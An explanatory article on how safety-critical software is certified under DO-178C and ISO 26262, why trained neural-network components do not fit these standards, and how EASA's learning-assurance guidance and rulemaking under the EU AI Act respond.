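# Certifying machine-learning components in aircraft, cars and other safety-critical systems

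## How safety-critical software is certified, and why trained components do not fit

Certification is how a public authority, or a manufacturer answering to one, establishes that a product is safe enough to use. For aircraft, the main authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Neither can test an aircraft in every situation it will meet, so both rely on evidence that the manufacturer gathers during development. For software, that evidence has followed one pattern for decades. Engineers specify what the program must do, programmers write the code, and reviewers and testers check that the code matches the specification.

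A learning-enabled component, or learned component, is a part of an engineered system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers want these components for tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image or a pedestrian at the edge of a road. The resulting program has no hand-written rules for a reviewer to compare with a requirement, so some of the evidence normally used to certify software is missing.

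### Hazards and assurance levels

US airworthiness rules require aircraft equipment to "perform their intended functions under all foreseeable operating conditions". *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from AVSI, an aerospace research consortium based at Texas A&M University, describes the usual way to show this. Before turning to the software, engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed or gave a wrong result. A reading light that goes out is a nuisance, but an altitude display that shows a believable but false height could kill everyone on board. The severity of the worst outcome determines the assurance level, which is the rigour that developers must apply to the function and to the hardware and software that implement it.

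| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft and many deaths | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | Statement and decision |
| C | Major: a marked rise in crew workload, perhaps injuries | Statement |
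| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Hardware parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure and combine into a probability of failure. A programming error, however, is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever certain inputs trigger it, so safety analysts give software no failure rate. As AVSI points out, they assume that work done to the assigned level is enough to keep design errors from contributing to the hazard. This work, called development assurance, consists of planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and code.

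Certification relies on process because software quality is hard to establish by testing alone. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) wrote in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that nobody had yet defined an objective test measure of software quality, and that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not work for software. It is also impossible to run a program on every possible input.

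### From requirement to code and back

The US standards body RTCA published DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues it as ED-12C. The standard sets objectives but does not prescribe a development method, so a team may plan everything in advance or work in short cycles. More objectives apply at higher levels, and at levels A and B people other than the developers must carry out many of the checks.

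Suppose a program controls the spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after landing. The team first writes high-level requirements, which describe the software's external behavior. For example, the software must extend the spoilers when the aircraft is on the ground with the throttles at idle, or when the pilot pulls the lever. The team then writes low-level requirements, which specify the signals, order of calculation and timing in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Some of these come from design choices and do not trace to any high-level requirement. The team must report these derived requirements to the safety analysts, who check that they introduce no new hazard.

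Every item in the chain has trace links in both directions. A reviewer can follow them from a high-level requirement down to the lines of code that implement it, or from any line of code back to the requirement that called for it. The reviewer can therefore identify code that no requirement calls for, because it has no such link.

Testers then write tests based on the requirements, not the code. Some tests use normal inputs and others use abnormal ones, such as an out-of-range sensor value. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes two checks on these tests. Analysts first confirm that the tests cover every requirement. They then measure structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code the tests executed. If part of the code never ran, the tests are too weak, a requirement is missing, or the program contains behaviour that no requirement describes.

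### Coverage of a single decision

Structural coverage has different levels, and the spoiler program is simple enough to illustrate them. A stands for weight on the wheels, B for throttles at idle and C for the pilot's lever. The code is "if (A and B) or C, extend the spoilers".

Statement coverage requires each statement to run at least once, which one test with A and B true achieves. Decision coverage also requires the whole expression to come out both true and false, so it needs a second test, such as one with A, B and C all false. But if the programmer had forgotten the pilot's lever (C) and written only "if A and B", the code would still pass both tests.

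Testing all eight combinations of three true-or-false conditions would catch the mistake. But the number of combinations doubles with each added condition, and NASA's software engineering handbook notes that running them all is often impractical. The compromise is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines as showing, by running the code, that each condition independently and correctly affects the outcome. In its simplest form, the tester changes one condition, holds the others fixed, and checks that the outcome changes.

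| Test | A | B | C | Outcome | What the test demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true | Starting point |
| 2 | false | true | false | false | Against test 1, only A has changed |
| 3 | true | false | false | false | Against test 1, only B has changed |
| 4 | true | false | true | true | Against test 3, only C has changed |

Four tests are enough here, instead of eight, and test 4 now exposes the forgotten lever because it returns false. With ten conditions, the minimum is eleven tests out of 1,024 combinations.

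A program can reach full MC/DC and still be wrong, because MC/DC measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. If one bracket is moved so that the code reads "A and (B or C)", all four tests still give the right answer and still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The two versions differ only when A is false and C is true, which is when the pilot pulls the lever in flight and the faulty code does nothing. A tester who wrote a case for that sentence of the requirement would find the fault. This is why testers derive tests from the requirements and use coverage only to check how thorough those tests are. The MC/DC requirement, which applies only at level A, is also expensive to meet. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

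### The counterpart for cars

Carmakers work to ISO 26262, first published in 2011, which addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, how often a vehicle is in the situation, and how well the driver could avert it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of the aviation order. Engineers then write and trace requirements, run tests and measure structural coverage, much as they do under DO-178C. ISO 26262 does not cover an automatic brake whose camera software runs exactly as built but overlooks a pedestrian, because nothing has malfunctioned. A separate standard, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers that case.

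### What training produces

Most of the learned components that aviation engineers have studied for certification are neural networks. A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of simple units called nodes. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a fixed offset called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function replaces negative sums with zero, so that a node with inputs a₁ to aₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ computes

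output = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b).

AVSI's example network has three inputs, three hidden layers of six nodes each and two outputs. Every node is connected to every node in the previous layer, which gives 102 weights. Fully connecting even a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale image to a first layer of 100 nodes takes a million weights for that layer alone.

A training algorithm sets these values, rather than a person. To build a runway detector, developers collect images and mark the runway's position in each one. These marked images are the training data. The algorithm runs them through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the marked positions, and calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the loss. It makes those changes and repeats the process, often going through the whole collection many times. The developers then freeze the weights.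 Running the frozen network on a new image is called inference. The network's generalisation is how well it performs on images that weren't used in training, which developers estimate with a test set they keep out of the training data.

A frozen network is not erratic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, stress that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. Their objection, as engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, is that the logic comes from correlations in the data and no person wrote it as a requirement. (The consistency has exceptions, and some of them matter a good deal.)

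### Where the steps fail

A team can write some high-level requirements for a trained component, such as that a detector shall find the runway in a stated share of daylight approaches, from a stated distance and with a stated error. It cannot write the low-level requirements for recognising a runway or a pedestrian. Describing a pedestrian as upright, on two legs and about a certain height leaves out a man in a wheelchair, a toddler, and a woman carrying a sheet of plywood. Engineers use machine learning for these tasks largely because they cannot write a complete description.

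So the training data take the place of the missing requirements, and AVSI judges them an inadequate substitute. The set may be incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the component will receive. If the data are the specification, nobody can show that leaving out snow-covered runways was an error. Developers therefore need to define the conditions of use, called the operational design domain, independently of the data, and they need a way to check the data against that definition.

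Tracing also fails, in both directions. A reviewer can point to the line of code that reads the spoiler lever, but not to the weights that stop the detector from mistaking a taxiway for a runway, because that behaviour is spread over many weights that also do other things. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) assumes that mapping individual weights to functions is practically impossible. The upward trace may be the more serious loss, because it exposes behaviour nobody asked for. AVSI illustrates the danger with a well-known story about an army classifier that seemed to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones but had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The essay cited in the footnote calls the story an urban legend, but the mechanism is real, because training rewards any feature that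 lowers the loss, whether or not it relates to the task.

Developers might try to avoid this problem by treating the weights as configuration data. DO-178C has a category for this, the parameter data item file, meant for tables that change what a program does without changing its code. Developers who use it must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

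Structural coverage also fails as a check on neural networks, because they pass it too easily. The inference code for a simple network is a few nested loops that, for each node in each layer, multiply and add, then replace a negative sum with zero. Any image will exercise every line. Apart from the loops, the only decision has a single condition, whether the sum is negative, and among thousands of nodes some sums will be negative and others positive. One image can therefore satisfy statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC together. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, from a paper on testing deep networks, in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would leave the coverage report much the same, although the detector could no longer find a runway. Branch coverage gives some evidence about the spoiler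 program's behaviour because the branches determine what it does. The network's behaviour depends instead on its weights, which coverage does not measure.

Human review is also less effective for trained networks. Much of development assurance consists of qualified people reading requirements, code and test cases. AVSI cites experiments in which image changes too small for a person to notice made a network's answer worse or wrong. A reviewer who finds the test images sensible has therefore learned little about how the network will handle slightly different ones.

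### The industry's gap analyses

Specialists from Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab and Thales documented most of this with FAA and NASA staff in AFE 87, the project behind the AVSI report. They reviewed more than 150 papers and found that the large literature on machine learning contained very little about safety assurance. They concluded that trained components remove the foundation of assurance at the level of the individual software item, and that no available technique restored equal confidence. They called the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient".

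AVSI considered much of the existing process necessary. It kept quality assurance, as well as hazard analysis and written requirements at system level. It also kept configuration control, which lets a team identify exactly which version of everything went into a product, and extended it to the datasets. It left the generation of code from a trained network, and the integration of that code with the aircraft's computers, to the standards that already govern them, because a mistake in the multiply-and-add loops is an ordinary programming error that ordinary methods will find.

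The AVSI report distinguishes between using machine learning only as a design aid and putting a learned component in the aircraft. If engineers use machine learning only to tune the settings of a conventional flight-control loop, for example, the aircraft still flies with a conventional controller and the usual verification applies in full. The report also distinguishes between components whose weights stay fixed after approval and those that keep learning in service. AVSI expected the first learned components in commercial aircraft to have fixed weights. A network that kept learning would soon differ from the one the authority had examined, so the report recommends that developers collect data from the field, retrain on the ground and have the new version certified before it flies.

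A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, examined the same problem the following year. SAE International published the resulting report on 30 April as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), or AIR6988, and EUROCAE published it in May as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), or ER-022. The committee compared the standards for software, hardware and whole systems, for ground equipment as well as aircraft, with the way developers typically build a learned component. EUROCAE says the purpose was to explain "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". Warwick's trade-press article *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported the conclusion that existing standards are not adequate for certifying artificial intelligence in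 safety-critical systems, and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance, the methods a regulator accepts for showing that a product meets a rule. That sounds harsher than AVSI's wording, but Bezzecchi and colleagues read the two reports as agreeing that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

Both verdicts leave open some uses of DO-178C as it stands. Dmitriev and colleagues thought the Statement of Concerns gave too little detail about particular objectives, so they examined the objectives one by one for a level D component. They treat training as a system-level activity outside the software standard, and give the finished network to the programmers as a set of low-level requirements, since its arithmetic translates directly into code. At level D, the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply. The remaining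 objectives mostly involve writing clear high-level requirements and testing the finished program against them, which a team can do for a runway detector as well as for other software. They conclude that a developer can meet every applicable objective.

The reasoning holds, but only because level D requires little evidence about the inside of a program. A later paper, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), applied the same kind of analysis at level C to a system that reads the signs beside runways. It reports that identifying the network's derived requirements is practically infeasible, identifies no relevant metric for how well tests cover the network's low-level requirements, and leaves statement coverage out of scope as unrepresentative. Approval at level C would need other evidence on these three points.

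Sources also disagree about whether the problem extends from components to whole systems. Dmitriev and colleagues think standard methods can meet the system-level objectives, because at that level each component is treated as a black box. AVSI is less confident. Aircraft designers guard against hardware failure by running the same software on several independent computers, which assumes that the software is correct. Three copies of one runway detector will all miss the same runway. If the assurance level is no longer good evidence that the software is correct, the argument for redundancy is weaker too.

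In EASA and FAA's *Abstraction Layer* (2023), a joint task force reduced development assurance to twenty criteria so that authorities could judge whether a standard from another industry might replace DO-178C. The task force excluded artificial intelligence and machine learning because, according to a note in the document, their challenges "go far beyond the development assurance topics" and call for new concepts of "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the data, the training and the trained model.

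## Evidence about the training process: EASA's learning assurance

EASA uses learning assurance in place of the low-level requirements and trace links that a trained network lacks. Like DO-178C, it relies on orderly, documented work. Developers still write requirements and test the finished program, but they also record how they collected and divided the data, which settings they trained with, why they chose one network over the others they tried, and how they converted it to run on the aircraft's computer.

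These records can reveal many of the ways training can go wrong. It is less clear whether they show that the finished network is good enough, and EASA limits what it will accept based on them.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

EASA defines learning assurance in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 2 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence (March 2024). The definition begins with "planned and systematic actions", as definitions of development assurance do. Developers therefore have to plan their work in advance and show that they followed the plan. A network that they adjusted until it seemed to work would not qualify, even if it performed well.

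These actions are meant to provide "an adequate level of confidence". How much confidence is adequate depends on the assurance level, and EASA relaxes or tightens its objectives to match.

Developers must establish that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". This part of the definition differs from that of development assurance. Such an error might be a batch of images with wrong labels, a loss function that rewards the wrong thing, or a test image also used for training. The finished network can give wrong answers even if the learning process had no errors. For example, a detector might miss two aircraft in a hundred because the data and the design allowed nothing better.

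The definition also covers the product, the machine-learning constituent (EASA writes "AI/ML constituent"), which must satisfy its requirements "at a specified level of performance". A constituent is a bounded group of hardware or software items that support one function. At least one item contains a trained model, and the others prepare its inputs and process its outputs. EASA introduced this unit between the whole system and the single software item because a network rarely does anything useful without the code around it. Specifying a level of performance is also a change from conventional practice, in which software like the spoiler program either obeys its requirement or has a fault. A detector meets its requirement at some rate.

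Finally, the constituent must have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Robustness concerns difficult or disturbed inputs, and EASA wants models to be robust in all foreseeable conditions. The definition does not specify how much of either is sufficient. That number has to come from the requirements and the safety assessment, not from record-keeping.

### Two projects with Daedalean

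EASA developed the process behind the definition with Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016 to build and certify a fully autonomous autopilot. In July 2019 they began a ten-month project called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). They published their report in March 2020, and EASA called it a first major step in defining learning assurance. The report's worked example was a system that uses camera images to guide an aircraft to a runway.

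A second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, explain that the first project had mostly studied a network's performance in the abstract, apart from the computers that train and run it. The second project covered those computers, explainability, and the network's place in a complete system. Its example was a detector that finds other aircraft in camera images.

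Daedalean was developing products of this kind, so it had both practical experience and a commercial interest in a workable route to approval. The report is a design study and carries a disclaimer that it should not create any expectation of future certification. Cima and colleagues add that other teams have successfully tried the process in other aviation applications, and that a separate certification working group, DEEL, reached compatible findings a year after the first report. This is fair evidence that engineers can follow the process, but little evidence about whether networks developed this way fail less often than others.

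Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from system requirements to software requirements to code, and the right arm goes back up through tests of the code, the software and the system, each against the requirements at the same level. CoDANN's main product was a W-shaped development process made from two Vs. The first V ends with a trained network that has passed its tests on the developers' machines, and the second ends with that network running on the aircraft's hardware.

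### From requirements to a trained network

The traffic detector can serve to illustrate each step, with figures chosen only for the example. The process starts with ordinary system engineering. Suppose the engineers decide that the system must notice a light aircraft two kilometres away within one second. The camera takes ten images in that time, and the system raises an alert if the network finds the aircraft in any of them. If the network finds it in half of all images, and each image is an independent chance, the probability of missing it ten times in a row is

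(1 − 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

But successive images are nearly identical. An aircraft that is hard to see against a dark hillside in the first image will probably be hard to see in the other nine, so the real probability of a miss could be far higher. The engineers must therefore set stricter requirements for the network than this calculation suggests. They record this step as a set of requirements for the constituent, linked to the system requirements above it. These include the operational design domain, which for this detector would cover things like daylight, weather and altitude.

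The next step is data management. The team collects images according to the requirements, marks the aircraft in them, and divides them into three sets. The training algorithm uses the first set to adjust the weights. Developers use the second, the validation set, to compare candidate networks, and hold back the third, the test set, until the end. The applicant has to produce the datasets and a history of each image: its source, who labelled it, how it was processed and which set it went into. Checking that the images represent the operational design domain requires its own set of methods.

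Before training, the team also has to decide how it will train the model. Cima and colleagues call this learning process management. It covers the performance measures, the network designs to try, the strategy for choosing among them, and the hardware and software to use. The team records these decisions in a plan, which reviewers can compare with what the team later did.

EASA's objective LM-03 covers the training environment, which is the hardware and software used for training. Applicants state how much credit they want for it, meaning how far their argument relies on it working correctly, and qualify it to match. If they will test the finished network thoroughly by other means, their argument relies very little on the training software, because a fault in it should show up as poor performance. If they want the authority to accept that the software kept the test images out of training,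 they need evidence that it did. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes a similar rule for AI-based tools. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but otherwise the qualification should match the risk.

The team trains a candidate model, measures it on the validation set, changes the design or settings, and repeats this until it has a best-performing model. The record includes the final weights and results, and a log of each run's data version and settings makes the result reproducible.

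The log also shows how many candidates the team tried, which affects how much the winning score means. Suppose 50 candidates each find 90% of aircraft in the long run, and the team measures each one on 1,000 validation images. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.0095,

or about one percentage point. If the candidates' errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 92% on average, although it is no better than the rest. (Real candidates tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller.) The test set exists to remove this flattery.

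The next step, verification of the trained network, therefore uses images that played no part in the choice. The cycle of training and comparison ends before this step and never uses the test set. Cima and colleagues make this correction to the 2020 report, whose wording could suggest that the cycle was part of verification. They allow a team to evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because otherwise the results no longer support any guarantee about new images. A test report records the measured performance, an estimate of how well the network will generalise (objective LM-04 calls for a bound on this) and a description of the failures. Safety analysts need to know, for example, if the detector often misses aircraft below the horizon, against fields and houses.

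### From the trained network to the aircraft

The verified network still exists only on the developers' machines. These usually have powerful processors that an aircraft cannot carry or that nobody has approved for flight, so engineers convert the network to run on a different computer. Under objective LM-06, applicants document any optimisation that could change the network's behaviour and assess its effect.

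One common optimisation is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and time. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and engineers store them in eight bits. Eight bits allow 256 values, which are Δ = 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most half of that, or 0.0039. This is tiny for one weight, but a node adds up many of them. In a node with 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1, the sum could move by as much as

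10,000 × 0.0039 ≈ 39

if every rounding error went the same way. If the errors are independent and evenly spread, most of them cancel and the typical shift is

√10,000 × Δ/√12 ≈ 0.23.

Even the smaller shift could push a faint aircraft below the threshold for an alert, and the network has many such nodes in succession.

A model's output can also change when engineers alter nothing on purpose. Computers round after each operation, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A processor that divides a sum among its cores differently from the training machine can therefore return a slightly different answer with the same weights.

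For these reasons the team verifies the converted network, which EASA calls the inference model, a second time. As with conventional software, testers measure how long the program takes to process an image and how much memory it uses, since an alert that arrives too late is useless. They also check that the accuracy measured on the training machines still holds. Cima and colleagues regard this check as fundamental whenever a performance guarantee comes from the original network, because the training platform shapes the result much more than a conventional development computer does. The training platform produces the behaviour itself rather than translating code that somebody wrote, as a compiler does. The team records the test results from the flight hardware and a comparison with the earlier results.

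Someone other than the developers then checks that the team used each dataset only for its proper purpose and that the data meet the requirements. The 2020 report called this step data verification. EASA later added learning to the name, so the step is now a review of the whole training history.

The remaining steps again follow established standards. Engineers verify the constituent against its requirements, connect it to the rest of the system and verify the combined system. The traffic detector feeds a tracker, a conventional program that follows each aircraft from one image to the next. The detector may also need a run-time monitor to recognise images unlike those in the training data, because the measured performance only applies to images like those the team tested. Cima and colleagues treat this monitoring as necessary for any guarantee about new data.

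The records let a reviewer follow the network from the system requirement to the program in the aircraft, but the reviewer still cannot trace requirements to individual weights. A team could also keep perfect records of producing a mediocre detector, and only the test results would reveal that it was mediocre. The FAA has its own objections to evidence about process. EASA's guidance mostly covers what applicants should achieve, not how. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point to the lack of guidance on tools and methods, and use a collision-avoidance system to show one way of filling the gap. SAE and EUROCAE are writing a more detailed industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from an open-source software project, lists it for publication at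 the end of 2026.

### AI Levels: who decides and who acts

EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have, as well as by the harm a failure could do. An AI Level describes how the system and its end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, share decisions and actions. The table's last column shows the scheme applied to a traffic system.

| AI Level | Division of authority | Possible traffic system |
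|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The user decides and acts, with better information | Marks other aircraft on a display |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The user decides and acts, with help in choosing | Suggests a turn |
| 2A: cooperation | The system can act automatically toward the user's goal, and the user can override it | Flies a turn at the pilot's direction |
| 2B: collaboration | The system and the user work toward a shared goal, and the user can override it | Works out an avoidance plan with the pilot and flies part of it |
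| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely | Avoids traffic under supervision from the ground |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The system decides and acts with no user involved | Avoids traffic with nobody supervising |

At Level 1 a person carries out every action, while a Level 2 system can select and carry out some of them. The user remains accountable at both levels. EASA thinks current accountability arrangements can cover Levels 1 and 2, but expects Level 3 to need new ones because a Level 3 system has full authority.

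An AI Level does not indicate how severe a failure would be. A Level 1A display leaves every decision to the pilot, but a pilot who trusts it may look out of the window less often. If the display then misses an aircraft, the failure is serious. EASA therefore considers both the AI Level and the severity of failure when it decides how deeply to apply its guidance.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, gives EASA's approval timetable in *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale. He says EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035 and to approve Level 3B systems in 2050. He advises training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now.

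### Explanations for engineers, and the risk that remains

EASA places learning assurance within a framework of four "building blocks". The first is a trustworthiness analysis, which describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. Every applicant must complete it in full. The second, AI assurance, includes learning assurance, the recording of data in service, and explanations for engineers and investigators. The third is human factors, and the fourth is AI safety risk mitigation. Applicants adjust the depth of the last three to the AI Level and the assurance level.

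Explainability means giving people reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in a form and at a time that suit them. A pilot needs a short explanation immediately, while developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need a detailed account of how the system works internally and have longer to study it. EASA calls the detailed kind "development and post-operations explainability". Its uses include finding how inputs relate to outputs, exposing bias, and identifying conditions in which the model performs poorly.

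For the traffic detector, an engineer might take an image in which the network found an aircraft, cover the aircraft with a patch of sky, and run the network again. If the network still reports an aircraft, it was responding to something else, perhaps a wisp of cloud that often appeared beside aircraft in the training images. A network that relies on such a shortcut could still score well on the test set if the test images contained the same coincidence. Covering other parts of the image one at a time produces a map of the regions that affected the answer. But each map explains only one image, so sensible maps for a thousand images do not rule out a strange one for the next. Cima and colleagues surveyed such techniques and looked for gaps in learning assurance that the techniques could fill. They found that researchers use "explainability" in different and sometimes conflicting senses, which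 makes it hard to turn into a requirement.

The fourth block addresses the possibility that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. Some risk then remains, and the applicant may have to reduce it in another way. For the traffic detector, this could mean adding a run-time monitor that switches the function off in unfamiliar conditions and alerts the pilot, or a separate receiver that picks up other aircraft's radio signals. Both would limit the consequences of errors that engineers cannot explain.

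The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejects the idea behind this block. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also argued that people should not accept a poorer understanding of a system because it is called AI. That warning is reasonable, since an applicant could be tempted to offer mitigation in place of assurance work that was merely difficult. But the first objection, taken literally, would exclude almost any deep network that processes camera images, including those that only help a pilot to see. Even when nobody can explain the network, a conventional backup may protect the aircraft as long as the backup works independently and takes over in time, both of which engineers can verify by ordinary means.

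### What EASA will accept at first

For supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, EASA will initially accept only constituents that contain no items at level A or B. The traffic detector could therefore support a function at level C but no higher. For unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data, the limit for airborne systems is level D. Equivalent limits apply to air traffic management, which has its own assurance-level scales.

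EASA gives two reasons for the limit on supervised learning. It has little operational experience with its guidance, and some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels do not yet have a means of compliance. The means for unsupervised learning are even less mature, and EASA gives bounds on generalisation as an example. EASA also concedes in the concept paper that current technology may not fully meet some of the objectives.

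A common way for aircraft designers to get around such limits is to assign a part a lower assurance level when another, independent part protects against its failure. EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning constituent, so a designer could not, for instance, present two level C networks as a level B pair. This fits AVSI's concern about redundancy, since two networks trained on similar images may well miss the same aircraft.

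EASA promises to revisit the restrictions as experience accumulates, but that experience will come from levels C and D, where failures do less harm and the objectives are less demanding. Years of good service at level C would show that applicants can follow the process and authorities can assess it. They would be weaker evidence about level A, where conventional analysis requires catastrophic failures to be so rare that a small fleet might never have one.

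### From roadmap to regulation

EASA published its plan, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0*, in February 2020. Cima and colleagues summarise its three phases: developing guidelines, turning them into regulations and means of compliance, and adapting these to later advances, up to fully autonomous operation. The first CoDANN project was one of the first projects in phase one. In December 2021 EASA issued the first concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. Roadmap 2.0 followed in May 2023, and Issue 2 of the concept paper added Level 2 in March 2024.

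Under Roadmap 2.0, EASA planned to first write general "Part-AI" provisions for all of aviation and then adapt the rules for each domain, such as aircraft design or air traffic management (AIN, *EASA Updates Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2023).

The concept papers are not binding by themselves, and EASA warns that following them does not guarantee approval. But an authority can make parts of them binding for one product through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a novel feature that existing rules do not cover. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects this way. An applicant may therefore have to meet parts of the guidance years before any general rule exists.

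The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, put the general rules into law. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements affect aviation through the Basic Regulation, the aviation law that defines EASA's role. Article 108 of the Act amends that law so that future aviation rules on AI in safety components must take the requirements into account.

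EASA opened rulemaking task RMT.0742 to do this. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 2 of the concept paper as the technical basis and divide the work into four parts: a general framework, its means of compliance and guidance, rule changes for domains named in Article 108, and rule changes for other domains such as airports. They list seventeen regulations or regulatory frameworks to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

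The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that EASA published for public comment on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the AI Act and could later extend to other parts of aviation. A rulemaking group helped prepare the draft, and Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales, CAE and Amazon among the group's members. Comments closed in March 2026.

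A second notice, which EASA originally planned for 2026, has to connect this general framework to the existing regulations for each domain. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first notice or issued the second.

| Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance, which EASA can apply to a project through a special condition |
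| EU AI Act, including Article 108 | In force from August 2024 | Binding law |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Draft guidance |
| Second NPA under RMT.0742 | Still to come in September 2026 | None |

### What the two latest drafts change

NPA 2025-07 stays close to Issue 2 in its technical scope. According to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations), it covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA told Halldale that the proposal also keeps initial limits on criticality. The draft does not allow a certified system to keep learning during operation. Developers would have to retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change, much as AVSI recommended in 2020. Organisations would also have to set measurable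 performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep records that investigators can trace.

Some of the changes between Issue 2 and the NPA concern the ethics objectives. According to slides EASA presented in November 2025, several of these objectives stay the same and others move to human factors. Overreliance, in which a user trusts a system too much, is one of the subjects that moved. This makes practical sense because overreliance depends heavily on displays, alerts and training, which human factors specialists already know how to test.

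The pilots' association has a more basic objection to the proposal, which is that humans should remain the sole decision-makers. It warns against any framework that could appear to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Level 2 does give AI such authority, under the user's oversight. Better records of how a model was trained cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether AI should have that authority.

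Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper goes further than the NPA. EASA (2026) released it in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and two techniques that earlier issues left out, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting in an environment, often a simulator, and receiving rewards for good results. Because the program's actions determine much of the data it learns from, developers have no fixed set of labelled examples to review. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and logical rules, so developers have to assure that store as well as the program that uses it.

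mefby's blog post on the paper's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes several other additions. A new Level 0 covers systems that process information in the background, without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. For Level 3, the draft distinguishes remote oversight, in which a person intervenes after an alert, from delegated oversight, in which an independent system takes over supervision. The risk-mitigation block, which in Issue 2 dealt with the opacity left after assurance, now deals with the dangers of automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight.

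The draft also presents the operational design domain as a substitute for traceability. A reviewer who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least confirm that it occurred under conditions the developers declared and tested. This is weaker than traceability because a network can still fail under those conditions.

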